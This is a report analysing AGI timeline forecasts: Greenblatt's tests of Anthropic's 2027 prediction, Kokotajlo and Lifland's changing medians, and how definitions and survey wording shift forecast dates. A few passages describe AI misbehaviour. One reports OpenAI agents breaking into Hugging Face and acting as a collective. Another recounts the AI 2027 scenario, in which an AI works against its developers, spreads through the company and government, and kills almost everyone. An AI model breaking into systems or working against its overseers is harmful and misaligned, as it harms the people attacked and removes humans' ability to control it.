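### Greenblatt's three tests

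In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from late 2025, researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to make the forecast precise enough to test. He inferred from Amodei's description that powerful AI could automate three kinds of work.

The AI Greenblatt described could do all or virtually all AI research, advancing the field without human help at least as fast as human researchers would. In most scientific fields, it could do virtually all the remote research at any given company or laboratory, once it had enough background. It could also do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. Greenblatt didn't require enough computing power to do all these jobs at once, but he thought there would be enough to do a substantial share of such work in the United States, perhaps more than a quarter.

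Greenblatt gave powerful AI in this sense about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027. He would consider Anthropic's forecast clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do any of the three by the start of July 2027. This rule is generous to Anthropic, because an AI that automated AI research but not office work would keep the forecast from being clearly false. The forecast wouldn't be clearly true either, and Greenblatt didn't say how to judge it in that case. He regarded AI research as the minimum, and as the easiest of the three for people inside an AI company to judge.

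Greenblatt also had to guess the probability. He thought "we expect" sounded like more than 50%, "could" sounded more like 25%, and "will be built during this Administration" implied perhaps 80% by January 2029. He settled on about 50% by early 2027. Well-calibrated forecasts of 50% are wrong half the time, so he warned against concluding too much from this one miss.

His own 6% came mainly from the trend in METR's task-length measurements, which pointed to AI completing half of 16-hour tasks by the end of 2026. He expected worse results on the messier tasks inside companies. Even making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, because research also depends on things like computing power. He thought breakthroughs large enough to beat the trend came about once a decade. After AI had fully automated engineering, powerful AI might still take another one to four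 years.

The objection he took most seriously was that AI had gone from hopeless to fairly decent at multi-step software work in about 18 months, so another 18 might be enough to automate it. METR's trend also had only a short track record of predictions. These points made him less certain, but he still thought powerful AI by early 2027 was less likely than not, even if AI had fully automated engineering by the end of 2026.

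Anthropic had published few intermediate forecasts that anyone could check sooner. In March 2025, Amodei said that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. Greenblatt believed the 90% forecast had failed. By January 2026, Axios reported that AI did 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, so the forecast would have come true a few months late if it referred only to Anthropic. But the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of its usefulness. In late 2025, Anthropic's employees estimated that Claude made them only 20% to 40% faster, although it was probably already writing most of their code.

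Greenblatt therefore worked out milestones himself by compressing the *AI 2027* scenario so that powerful AI arrived in March 2027. On this schedule, AI would succeed at most day-long engineering tasks inside an AI company by March 2026, most two-week tasks by June and most tasks that take many months by September. By December it would have fully automated research engineering. Greenblatt's own expectation was that AI would be roughly at the schedule's March 2026 level in December 2026.

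### Powerful AI against the systems of December 2026

AI has most clearly met Amodei's description in mathematics. He used "prove unsolved mathematical theorems" to illustrate genius, and AI now does this regularly. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results.

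AI is much less impressive at ordinary research work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), when staff gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Staff choose which tasks to give the agents, so the rate for all research tasks of that length could well be lower.

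These results are a long way from automating AI research. If the overall rate kept rising by 23 points every seven months, it would reach about 76% by July 2027, and only for tasks that take a person an afternoon. This projection would be too low if progress is speeding up. The results also fall short of even the March 2026 milestone in the Redwood Research schedule, which required success on most tasks that take a full day. That comparison is rough, because the schedule concerned engineering at Anthropic and the results concern research at OpenAI.

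Estimates of how much AI speeds up development are harder to use. In June, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代* (2026), Amodei put the gain in research and development productivity at 20% to 30% and rising exponentially. That sounds far below the near-tripling of engineers' speed in Greenblatt's schedule for that month, but he also estimates that a large gain in engineering speed produces a much smaller gain in overall progress. By November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) was reporting that Anthropic developed its AI twice as quickly as the year before. Some of that speedup could come from more staff and computing power, and even with a doubling, people could still be doing essential parts of the work.

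Whether AI can work alone for days or weeks depends on whether that means the time a person would need for the task or the time the AI spends on it. Greenblatt couldn't tell which Amodei meant. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher took 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. That nearly fits the second meaning, except that a researcher was involved. On the first meaning, OpenAI's agents were failing at more than half of tasks that would take a person a few hours.

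Today's models have the interfaces Amodei lists, but not the level of skill he specifies. GPT-6 Astra's OSWorld 2.0 results show that it can use ordinary software, but not that it does so better than the most capable people in the world. It took about 40 minutes per task, so it would be ten times as fast as a person only if a person needed nearly seven hours, though Amodei allows for delays caused by slow software.

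The copies can cooperate. Amodei described the OpenAI agents that broke into another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026 as acting like a "fanatically devoted collective", with some sacrificing themselves for the group. Running models in large numbers is probably the easiest condition to meet, since AI companies already serve many users at once. But the models fail at half of afternoon-long research tasks, so millions of copies would not yet amount to a "country of geniuses".

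### How the forecast could come true

No publicly known AI met the full definition of "powerful AI" by early December 2026. A defender of Anthropic could still treat the term as covering a range of capability and say that the forecast was coming true. Greenblatt himself raised the possibility that the forecast refers to the lower end of this range, which AI would reach first, while the description in "Machines of Loving Grace" fits the middle or the top.

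Anthropic's March 2025 wording, which is easier to satisfy, gives this reading some support. Amodei's essay names five fields as examples, so "most" of them means at least three. The case is strong for mathematics and arguable for programming, so a defender of this reading would need only one more from biology, engineering and writing. A claim about writing would be the hardest to refute, because no test can settle whether a novel is extremely good.

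Greenblatt thought it would be "pretty misleading" for Anthropic to have meant this, since the submission describes nearly the same system as the essay. The other properties also count against this reading. Both lists include long stretches of autonomous work, and an AI could surpass the best mathematicians while still needing someone to check on it every few hours. Amodei's definition also requires a single system to have all the properties, so separate systems for proofs, computer use and teamwork would not meet it.

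A company could also fulfil the forecast by building powerful AI without releasing it. Neither Amodei nor Anthropic promised that powerful AI would be on sale by early 2027. Greenblatt accepted that a company might keep it secret, though he expected strong public evidence soon afterwards.

The wording matters even more than the definition. "Could come as early as 2026" is compatible with powerful AI arriving in 2027 or in 2050, so the forecast can hardly turn out to be false, and its author deserves little credit if it is right. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, a forecast that could be proved wrong by the middle of 2027. In its submission, it wrote that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which can't be proved wrong until January 2029. If powerful AI arrived in 2028, the announcement would be wrong and the submission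 right, although both were published in the same month and described the same system.

A slowdown could also be used to defend the forecasts if powerful AI arrives late. Amodei's 2023 forecast explicitly assumed that nobody would slow AI for safety reasons, while Anthropic's "we expect" had no such condition. Amodei is now campaigning for a slowdown. If powerful AI is late because governments or companies act on his advice, the delay will be little evidence about whether his view of the technology was right, but Anthropic's published forecast will still have been wrong.

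## Kokotajlo, Lifland and AI that automates coding or matches top experts

Unlike Amodei, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have given medians for years. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a history of both men's median dates for AGI. It begins in 2018 and has a quotation or explanation for almost every entry, which makes their forecasts the best-documented case of changing AGI dates. The history lists every entry as a forecast of AGI, but Kokotajlo's original statements also refer to a point of no return, the automation of remote jobs and an intelligence explosion, and Lifland's early ones are about transformative AI. Only since 2025 have both men regularly dated events they had defined closely enough to compare like for like.

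### Superhuman coder, Automated Coder and TED-AI

The forecasts published with *AI 2027* used a milestone called the superhuman coder, an AI that can do the coding involved in AI research as well as a company's best engineer, but faster, and cheaply enough for the company to run many copies. The group's next model, from December 2025, replaced this milestone with the Automated Coder (AC), which only has to be good enough that a company would prefer it to its human software engineers.

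An AI could qualify as an AC without matching the best engineer at everything. If it were fast and cheap enough, a company might prefer it to human engineers who still wrote better code in a few areas. The AC is therefore a somewhat lower standard, and a forecaster should expect it first.

TED-AI is a much broader milestone, because it would have to match top experts in law, medicine and biology as well as in programming. The group uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI in its charts. The Superhuman AI Researcher comes between the AC and TED-AI, since it has to choose and interpret experiments and also write the code for them.

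Even these definitions vary slightly from one statement to the next. In August, TED-AI had to be "at least as good as" top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In November, Lifland and colleagues introduced it as AI that can automate all white-collar work, then a few paragraphs later described it as AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks. In December, Lifland (2026) wrote "nearly all white-collar work" in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. These are probably loose summaries of one definition, but AI could automate "nearly all" white-collar work several years before it automates "all" of it if the last few jobs turn out to be hard to automate.

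### Kokotajlo's dates since 2018

Kokotajlo began following AI around 2013, but the AI Futures Project found no numerical forecasts from before 2018. These are the main entries since then, with the event he referred to each time:

| When | Median | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 (inferred) | Human-machine intelligence parity |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 (inferred) | Human-level machine intelligence |
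| November 2020 | 2030 | A "point of no return" |
| August 2021 | 2029 | Unspecified "AI timelines" |
| December 2022 | 2027 | Unspecified "timelines" |
| November 2023 | 2027 | AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs |
| February 2024 | 2027 | AGI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | AGI |
| April 2025 | 2028 | Intelligence explosion |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | AGI |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | TED-AI |

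Kokotajlo's median moved 20 years earlier between 2018 and early 2020, and another 20 years earlier by November 2020. The first move is mostly guesswork, because the group inferred both medians from his probability for 2040, which had risen from 30% to 40%. The event he was forecasting probably stayed the same. The Metaculus question he answered in 2018 might resolve before TED-AI arrives, but the group says he read it at the time as something like TED-AI.

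The second move took less than a year, and the event being forecast changed at the same time. In November 2020 he put about 50% on the point of no return coming by 2030. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) defines this as the time after which human decisions can, for practical purposes, no longer change the outcome. It lists the point of no return separately from the arrival of an AI with particular abilities, AI visibly taking over, and everyone being dead.

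The *AI 2027* scenario shows how far apart these events could be. As Lifland summarizes it in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a committee of officials and company staff votes on whether to slow down after signs that the AI is working against its developers. In the ending where they keep racing, the AI improves itself, spreads through the company and the government, and kills almost everyone in 2030. The point of no return would come at or soon after the vote, perhaps two or more years before the deaths.

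A point of no return could come before AGI, for example if governments and companies locked themselves into a race they couldn't stop. It could also come after AGI, if people controlled AGI for years before losing that control. Forecasting a different event could therefore have made Kokotajlo's revision look larger or smaller than it was. If he expected the point of no return ten years before AGI, his AGI forecast had moved only 10 years earlier, not 20. If he expected it after AGI, his AGI forecast had moved more than 20 years earlier.

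His later statements suggest that most of the change was real. By November 2023 he was giving 2027 for the automation of nearly all remote work, which is much closer to TED-AI than to a point of no return. If he had privately expected AGI only in 2040 when he made the 2020 forecast, he would have had to bring it forward by about 13 years in the next three. He described no such shift. He said that he already had a 2029 median when he joined OpenAI in 2022 and that things had since gone mostly as he expected. He also had an obvious reason to change his mind in mid-2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3, a far more capable language model than its predecessor, though the history doesn't give his reason.

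From the end of 2022 to January 2025 he kept 2027 as his median, although he described the event differently in different statements. These forecasts are consistent if he expected all these events within a few months of each other, as someone might who expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself, becomes better at doing so, and advances faster and faster. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. Someone who expects such rapid progress would change their date much less when the milestone changes than someone who expects each step to take years.

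But nobody seems to have recorded precisely what "2027" referred to, so outside readers had little chance of knowing. On AXRP in August 2026, the host asked Lifland, one of the scenario's main authors, why it had superhuman AI arriving in 2027. Lifland replied that the answer depended on the milestone. He recalled 2027 as Kokotajlo's median for AGI "or maybe superintelligence", then suggested that the median for superintelligence might have been 2030.

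Forecasts given only as a year are also imprecise. The AI Futures Project's graph places a forecast of "2027" in the middle of 2027. Kokotajlo's change in February 2025 from 2027 to 2028 therefore appears as one year, but it could have been as small as December 2027 to January 2028 or as large as nearly two years. He said he changed his forecast mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who had estimated when AI would master a set of research-engineering tests and then added time for the gaps between those tests and real work.

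### Lifland's dates since 2020

In 2020, Lifland gave a median of 2041 on Metaculus for "weakly general AI". His next recorded median, in 2021, was about 2060, for transformative AI. Plotting both as "AGI" would misleadingly show a 19-year delay, because the second forecast was for a much harder event. The AI Futures Project avoids this by listing his AGI median before 2021 as unknown and noting that it was probably later than 2041.

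His move to about 2050 in July 2022 looks like a real revision. He had badly underestimated AI's progress on a test of competition mathematics and a test of knowledge across many subjects. He raised his probability for 2036 from a little over 10% to about 20%, apparently for the same event.

By January 2024 his median was 2038, which he gave in a survey for a workshop on AI scenarios. The history counts this as a forecast of AGI, so some of the 12-year change may come from the switch from transformative AI to AGI. If he expected AGI to arrive several years before it transformed the world, the switch alone would have made his date earlier by those years. If he thought that a less capable AI could transform the world before AGI arrived, the switch would have made his date later and hidden part of his revision. He didn't forecast both events at the same time, so the switch could have moved his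 date in either direction.

Lifland no longer remembers exactly why he changed his forecast. He suggests that AI, including GPT-4, had advanced faster than he expected, and that he may also have thought more about Cotra's 2022 update. If he moved his forecast towards hers without adopting her lower bar for transformative AI, he may have treated a change in her definition as evidence about how fast AI is progressing.

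His median fell to 2035 in mid-2024, to 2032 in December and to 2031 in April 2025. He attributes the first change at least partly to spending a lot of time with people who expected AGI sooner. In 2021 he had deliberately discounted such people's views, because he thought people who expected AGI soon were more likely to work on AI or AI safety. The December change had firmer grounds, since AI had done better than he would have guessed on RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, and early versions of the group's model gave earlier dates than he had expected.

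### The longer forecasts of 2025

Both men then moved their dates later. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's moved from 2028 to December 2030, about two and a half years if 2028 means mid-2028. Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035, about three and a half years. In November 2025 Kokotajlo said progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland cited corrections to the group's model, evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down, and early results from the new model.

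The change of coding milestone makes it harder to tell how much of Lifland's delay concerned coding. In April 2025 his median for a superhuman coder was 2030. In January 2026 his median for the AC was early 2032. The two dates suggest a delay of about a year and a half, but the AC is the easier milestone. His new forecast for a superhuman coder would have been later than early 2032, making the delay in his coding forecast longer than the dates suggest. If he expected the superhuman coder six months after the AC, for instance, the delay was about two years.

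The same switch exaggerates the increase in the time he expected between automated coding and TED-AI. In April 2025 he got his TED-AI date by adding a year to his date for the superhuman coder. By January 2026 he had about three years between the AC and TED-AI. Some of the two extra years come from the AC arriving earlier than a superhuman coder would. The rest are there because he expected slower progress from coding to everything else, even though he had already shortened the model's estimate of that stage because the model left out AI's effect on hardware research and the wider economy. The switch doesn't affect the TED-AI dates, because the history uses TED-AI throughout this period.

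### How newspapers measured the delay

Around the start of 2026, several newspapers reported on the group's new model. *The Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The newspapers correctly reported that Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later, but most measured the change from the wrong starting point.

When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the most likely year, but his median was already 2028. The AI Futures Project says that *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* compared the old most likely year with the new model's result with every parameter at its median. *The Washington Post* also compared 2027 with Kokotajlo's new medians. For TED-AI, that second comparison makes a delay of about two and a half years look like one of about three and a half.

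The same four papers also attributed the date on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although it was calculated from Lifland's parameters. This mistake could matter more than the first because Lifland's median for TED-AI was about four years later than Kokotajlo's, so a reader who confused the two could see a long delay even if neither had changed his mind. The website named Lifland as the source of the parameters, but the group later made Kokotajlo's parameters the default to prevent the confusion.

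A third error was to suggest that the group had been confident about 2027. On publication, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gave Kokotajlo's median as 2028 and those of other team members as the later 2020s or early 2030s. It recommended reading the story as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a 20% chance of events moving at least that quickly. The scenario kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and changing it would be annoying. Lifland told AXRP that moving the story even to 2028 would have taken a lot of work.

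The group accepts some of the blame because it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely years very prominently. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note near the top of *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The note was probably never going to be enough, because people remember the year in a title, and this title gave one year without a probability.

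### The updates of April and August 2026

In April 2026 both men's forecasts became shorter again, this time with no change of milestone. As the AI Futures Project reported, Lifland's AC date moved by a similar amount to Kokotajlo's:

| Median | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AC | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, AC | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |
| Kokotajlo, TED-AI | December 2030 | About mid-2029 |
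| Lifland, TED-AI | January 2035 | About mid-2033 |

Over three months, each date moved about a year and a half earlier. The AC and TED-AI dates moved together, so both men had mainly changed their minds about how soon AI would automate coding, not about how long it would then take to reach TED-AI. The changes reversed more than half of the delay in Kokotajlo's forecasts since April 2025 and a little under half of the delay in Lifland's.

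In the August update, the group slightly shortened its forecasts and introduced a new way to estimate when an AC would arrive. It had relied on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, but nobody knew what length corresponded to an AC. Lifland and colleagues now preferred "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. In their simplest model, the uplift minus one grows exponentially until it reaches the level corresponding to an AC.

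Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2 at the time, that the AC required an uplift of 20, and that uplift minus one doubled every five months. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the AC in about May 2028. The full model typically requires an uplift of 32, which would move the date to about September 2028. Raising the threshold by 60% therefore delays the AC by less than four months. Disagreement about the doubling time matters more. The group got a doubling time of about three and a half months from surveys of Anthropic's employees, and using that figure with the threshold of 20 would bring the AC forward to about November 2027.

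When two coding milestones are this close together and AI is improving exponentially, forecasting one instead of the other need not change the predicted date much. The same reasoning doesn't apply to switching from a coding milestone to TED-AI, which requires other abilities, not just more coding ability.

The AI Futures Project also dated the AC by extrapolating AI companies' revenue, and found that all three methods gave similar results, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. He had guessed the parameters for each method before seeing the results, although the group admits it could have leaned towards its existing views without noticing. The group also estimated that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the speed of *AI 2027*. At 75%, the AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. To take account of this, Kokotajlo set his AC forecast one month earlier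 than the model's.

### The return to 2027

Three months later the forecasts moved much further. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's forecast, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November.

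On November 10 all the authors forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. In August Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, so his median for the same milestone had moved at least a year earlier in three months. The others had expected it later than he did, so their forecasts had moved even more. They also gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. If that range covers their individual estimates, some of them had medians before the end of 2027 and others had later ones. In April, Lifland's median had been around 2033.

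Several of their methods gave 2027. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's "research taste", its judgment about which experiments are worth running, gave July or September 2027. A trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI had automated gave late 2027. The group's main model gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, and a later date when those futures also had to match a slower pace in May. Extrapolating employees' reports of how much AI sped them up gave mid-2028.

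Most of these methods rely on recent evidence from one company, and METR's estimate was rough. METR would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. At 1.3 times, with AI responsible for 80% of the increase, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2. The authors used the same figure for May, so there would have been almost no growth over six months to extrapolate. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they had not worked out why their model had missed the acceleration.

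Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also suspects that many forecasters were correcting an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster internal progress for months. If he is right, the speedup began before the large change in forecasts in November.

The new forecast differs from the group's original one, although the update's title, which ends with "Will Happen in 2027 After All", could suggest a return to it. In April 2025, 2027 was only the most likely year, and Lifland's median for AGI was 2031. The new forecast gives more than a 50% chance to 2027 alone, but for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is a lower bar than AGI as the group defines it. Lifland had never before given such an early date for either milestone. The forecast is closer to a return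 for Kokotajlo, whose median for AGI was 2027 until January 2025.

### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Since August, the group has assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, because it considers this more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are. The assumption changes a forecast more if the forecaster had thought a long slowdown was likely. In August, Brendan Halstead published his own forecasts for the first time, lowering the model's probabilities for the AC to 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. Suppose he had also thought there was a 30% chance that governments would halt progress towards the AC until after 2035. Without the assumption, his probabilities would be 70% of those figures, or 42% by 2030 and 56% by 2035. His median would move from before 2030 to the early 2030s, although his view of the technology would be the same.

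Milder measures have much smaller effects. Lifland estimated what would happen if companies had to wait before using a new model to develop its successors, as Amodei has proposed. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by a median of about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

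The November forecast assumes only "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which is a looser condition than the August one. A 14-day wait would break the August condition but probably not the November one. By Lifland's estimates, this difference shifts the forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher by less than a month, whereas Kokotajlo's median for it moved by a year or more between the two updates.

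## How much of the reported revision comes from changed definitions

No published study seems to have measured how much of the change in people's AGI forecasts comes from changes in what they mean by AGI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organization RAND. They conclude that unclear definitions explain some, but not all, of the disagreement about AGI, since people with similar training who look at the same data often still disagree widely. But they don't estimate how much definitions explain, and their conclusion is about differences between people, not changes in one person's forecast.

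To measure directly how much of the revision comes from changed definitions, researchers would need forecasters to predict dates for several well-defined events every few months, and a record of what the same people told journalists about "AGI". The AI Futures Project's history of its own forecasts comes close to this for two people. Estimates for everyone else have to rely on less direct evidence, starting with how much a predicted date moves when only the wording changes.

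### What a change of wording does

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the group found email addresses for 20,066 of them, offered $50 for taking part and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes a survey that asked about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions excluded work for which being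 human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and asked when automation would be feasible, not when it would be adopted.

Each respondent was randomly assigned either the task question, which 1,714 people answered, or the occupation question, which 774 answered. Half of each group estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half estimated the chance within three fixed periods. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

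This gap of 69 years is odd because the date for occupations should be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation, or be close to it.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before the occupation question, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured such a job may well give a later date than someone who reads "every task" without picturing any particular task. The gap has persisted, at 75 years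 in the 2016 survey and 104 years in the 2022 survey.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found the gap between tasks and occupations in the raw answers, so the curve fitting didn't create it either. Among people who estimated years, the median answer for an even chance was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations. Among people who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations. The choice between years and probabilities also had a large effect. For the task question, the 50% date was 17 years away among people who estimated years and 34 among people who gave probabilities.

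The wording of a question can move a forecast date much further than a year of news about AI. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the task date moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. Someone who compared the 2022 task date with the 2023 occupation date would have concluded that researchers now expected human-level AI 56 years later, although both dates had moved earlier. Adamczewski found that the task date gets far more coverage than the occupation date, and he recommends combining them into one estimate, which has a median of 2073 by his method. A combined estimate would prevent selective quoting but hide the contradiction between the two answers.

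The gap is weaker evidence about how any one person would react to new wording. A researcher who saw both questions side by side might notice the inconsistency and change one of the answers. Adamczewski also found that opinions about occupations were polarized for 2080 and 2100, with one large group of respondents putting the chance near zero and another putting it near 100%. The 69-year gap is therefore a difference between two averages and doesn't describe a typical person's reaction.

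Many respondents probably also made up their answers on the spot. Alexander notes in *Through a Glass Darkly* that many of them work on things like computer vision or robot arms and may never have considered the question in these terms, which is when small changes in wording matter most. Wording should have less effect on people who forecast AI for a living. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's dates for the AC and TED-AI were only about a year apart, although they differ much more than the survey's two questions.

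The answers to the two questions show more similar changes in researchers' beliefs than the shifts in years suggest. Between 2022 and 2023, the occupation date moved 48 years earlier and the task date moved 13 years earlier. But the wait for all occupations fell from about 142 years to 93, and the wait for all tasks fell from 37 years to 24, both drops of about 35%. Sarma and colleagues write that the size of the shift varies substantially with the definition, which is true in years but not in proportion to the wait. The changes did not match in this way between 2016 and 2022, when the task date moved one year earlier while the occupation date moved 28 years later. Observers therefore can't rely on proportional changes to recognize a change of belief without knowing which definition people had in mind.

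AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its methods *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon". In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. The 2023 figures predate most of the public statements by Altman, Hassabis and Amodei.

### Following the same people

An average forecast can stay the same even when individual forecasters change theirs. *Forecasting AI Progress*, which reports on a 2019 survey, found no significant change since 2016 in when researchers overall expected high-level machine intelligence. But among those who had also taken part in 2016, the forecast for the same event moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076.

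A chart from April 2026 avoids this problem by tracking individual forecasts since 2023. It includes only people who made at least two forecasts with specific dates and some indication of uncertainty, and who used a similar definition of AGI. The standard was AI that can do most purely cognitive labor better, faster and more cheaply than people.

In 2023 and 2024, most people on the chart moved their dates earlier. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community all moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier, including the person who made the chart.

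The chart's creator admits being generous about definitions. Some forecasters on the chart used different definitions at different times, and it counts both a superhuman coder and the automation of 99% of remote work as AGI, though the first could come years before the second. The chart also groups forecasts into four periods, so one made in August 2025 appears under late 2025. Many of the uncertainty ranges are guesses. The delay shown for Amodei is especially doubtful because he hasn't published a median.

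The inclusion rule limits the chart even more. It excludes people whose definitions differed too much, whose dates are the most likely to have moved because of a changed definition. Someone who talks about AGI as loosely as Altman, without a range of uncertainty, wouldn't qualify. The chart is therefore decent evidence that people with fairly stable definitions changed their minds, but it doesn't show how many people have stable definitions. Because it covers "everyone who changed their date", it also leaves out those who didn't, and people may be more likely to publish a new forecast when their view has changed dramatically.

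More detailed records support both recent changes of direction in Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because it used a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. The forecast moved later even though the new milestone was slightly easier to reach.

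The two men moved their dates earlier again in April 2026 without changing the milestone. AI Futures Project explained that Kokotajlo now thought the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He had also reduced the task length he thought an AC would need to manage with 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one. This reduction resembles the "lower bar" in Cotra's 2022 update, but Kokotajlo had changed only his estimate of the test result an AC would achieve, not the definition of an AC.

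### Questions with fixed wording

On Metaculus, a question's wording stays the same while thousands of people update their answers. Alexander describes the site's two main questions about general AI. The easier one requires an AI to play video games, interpret ambiguous sentences and pass the SAT, a US college entrance exam. The harder one requires it to answer questions on any subject at an expert level, pass programming interviews and assemble a Lego set. Both also require the AI to pass a Turing test, in which it has to seem human in conversation, and to explain its choices to the judges.

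These dates have moved by decades. The forecast for the easier question started at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, rose by about 15 years and then fell sharply again in April 2022, when Google published a paper on its language model PaLM. Up to 2023 the forecasts for the two questions moved more or less together, which Alexander took as a sign that forecasters were reacting to general AI progress rather than the particular tasks. Sarma and colleagues report that such estimates have fallen from about 50 years to about five, even for questions that involve robotics.

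The Metaculus figures also fit the first two turns on the chart. Grace and colleagues give a Metaculus median of 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025, and in February 2026 the forecast for the harder question was April 2033. If all three figures are for the harder question, its forecast moved eight years earlier and then about two years later. The February figure is too early to test the third turn, towards shorter forecasts in spring 2026. The forecast for the easier question has been October 2027, which leaves little room for it to move earlier.

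Fixed wording keeps the written definition the same, but new people may join the site and read the words differently. A question can also become a worse guide to AGI as AI develops. For example, slow progress in robotics could delay the forecast date for an AI that assembles Lego while forecasts for office work move earlier. Forecasts can also change without new evidence. Alexander thinks forecasters overreacted to GPT-3 and then added most of the years back "for approximately no reason".

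Some people may keep saying that AI is the same number of years away, which moves their forecast a year later every year even though their definition hasn't changed and they don't think their view has. Alexander compared the dates that researchers gave in 2016 and 2022 for 32 specific milestones, such as folding laundry. The median milestone moved three years later over those six years, half the shift expected if researchers had kept giving the same number of years. This habit could explain part of the delay in 2025, but not why dates moved earlier before and after that.

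A stronger control is to ask the same people the same question twice. In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) to rate how large AI's impact would be by 2040. On its scale, level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The panel answered again in April and May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among the 264 people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

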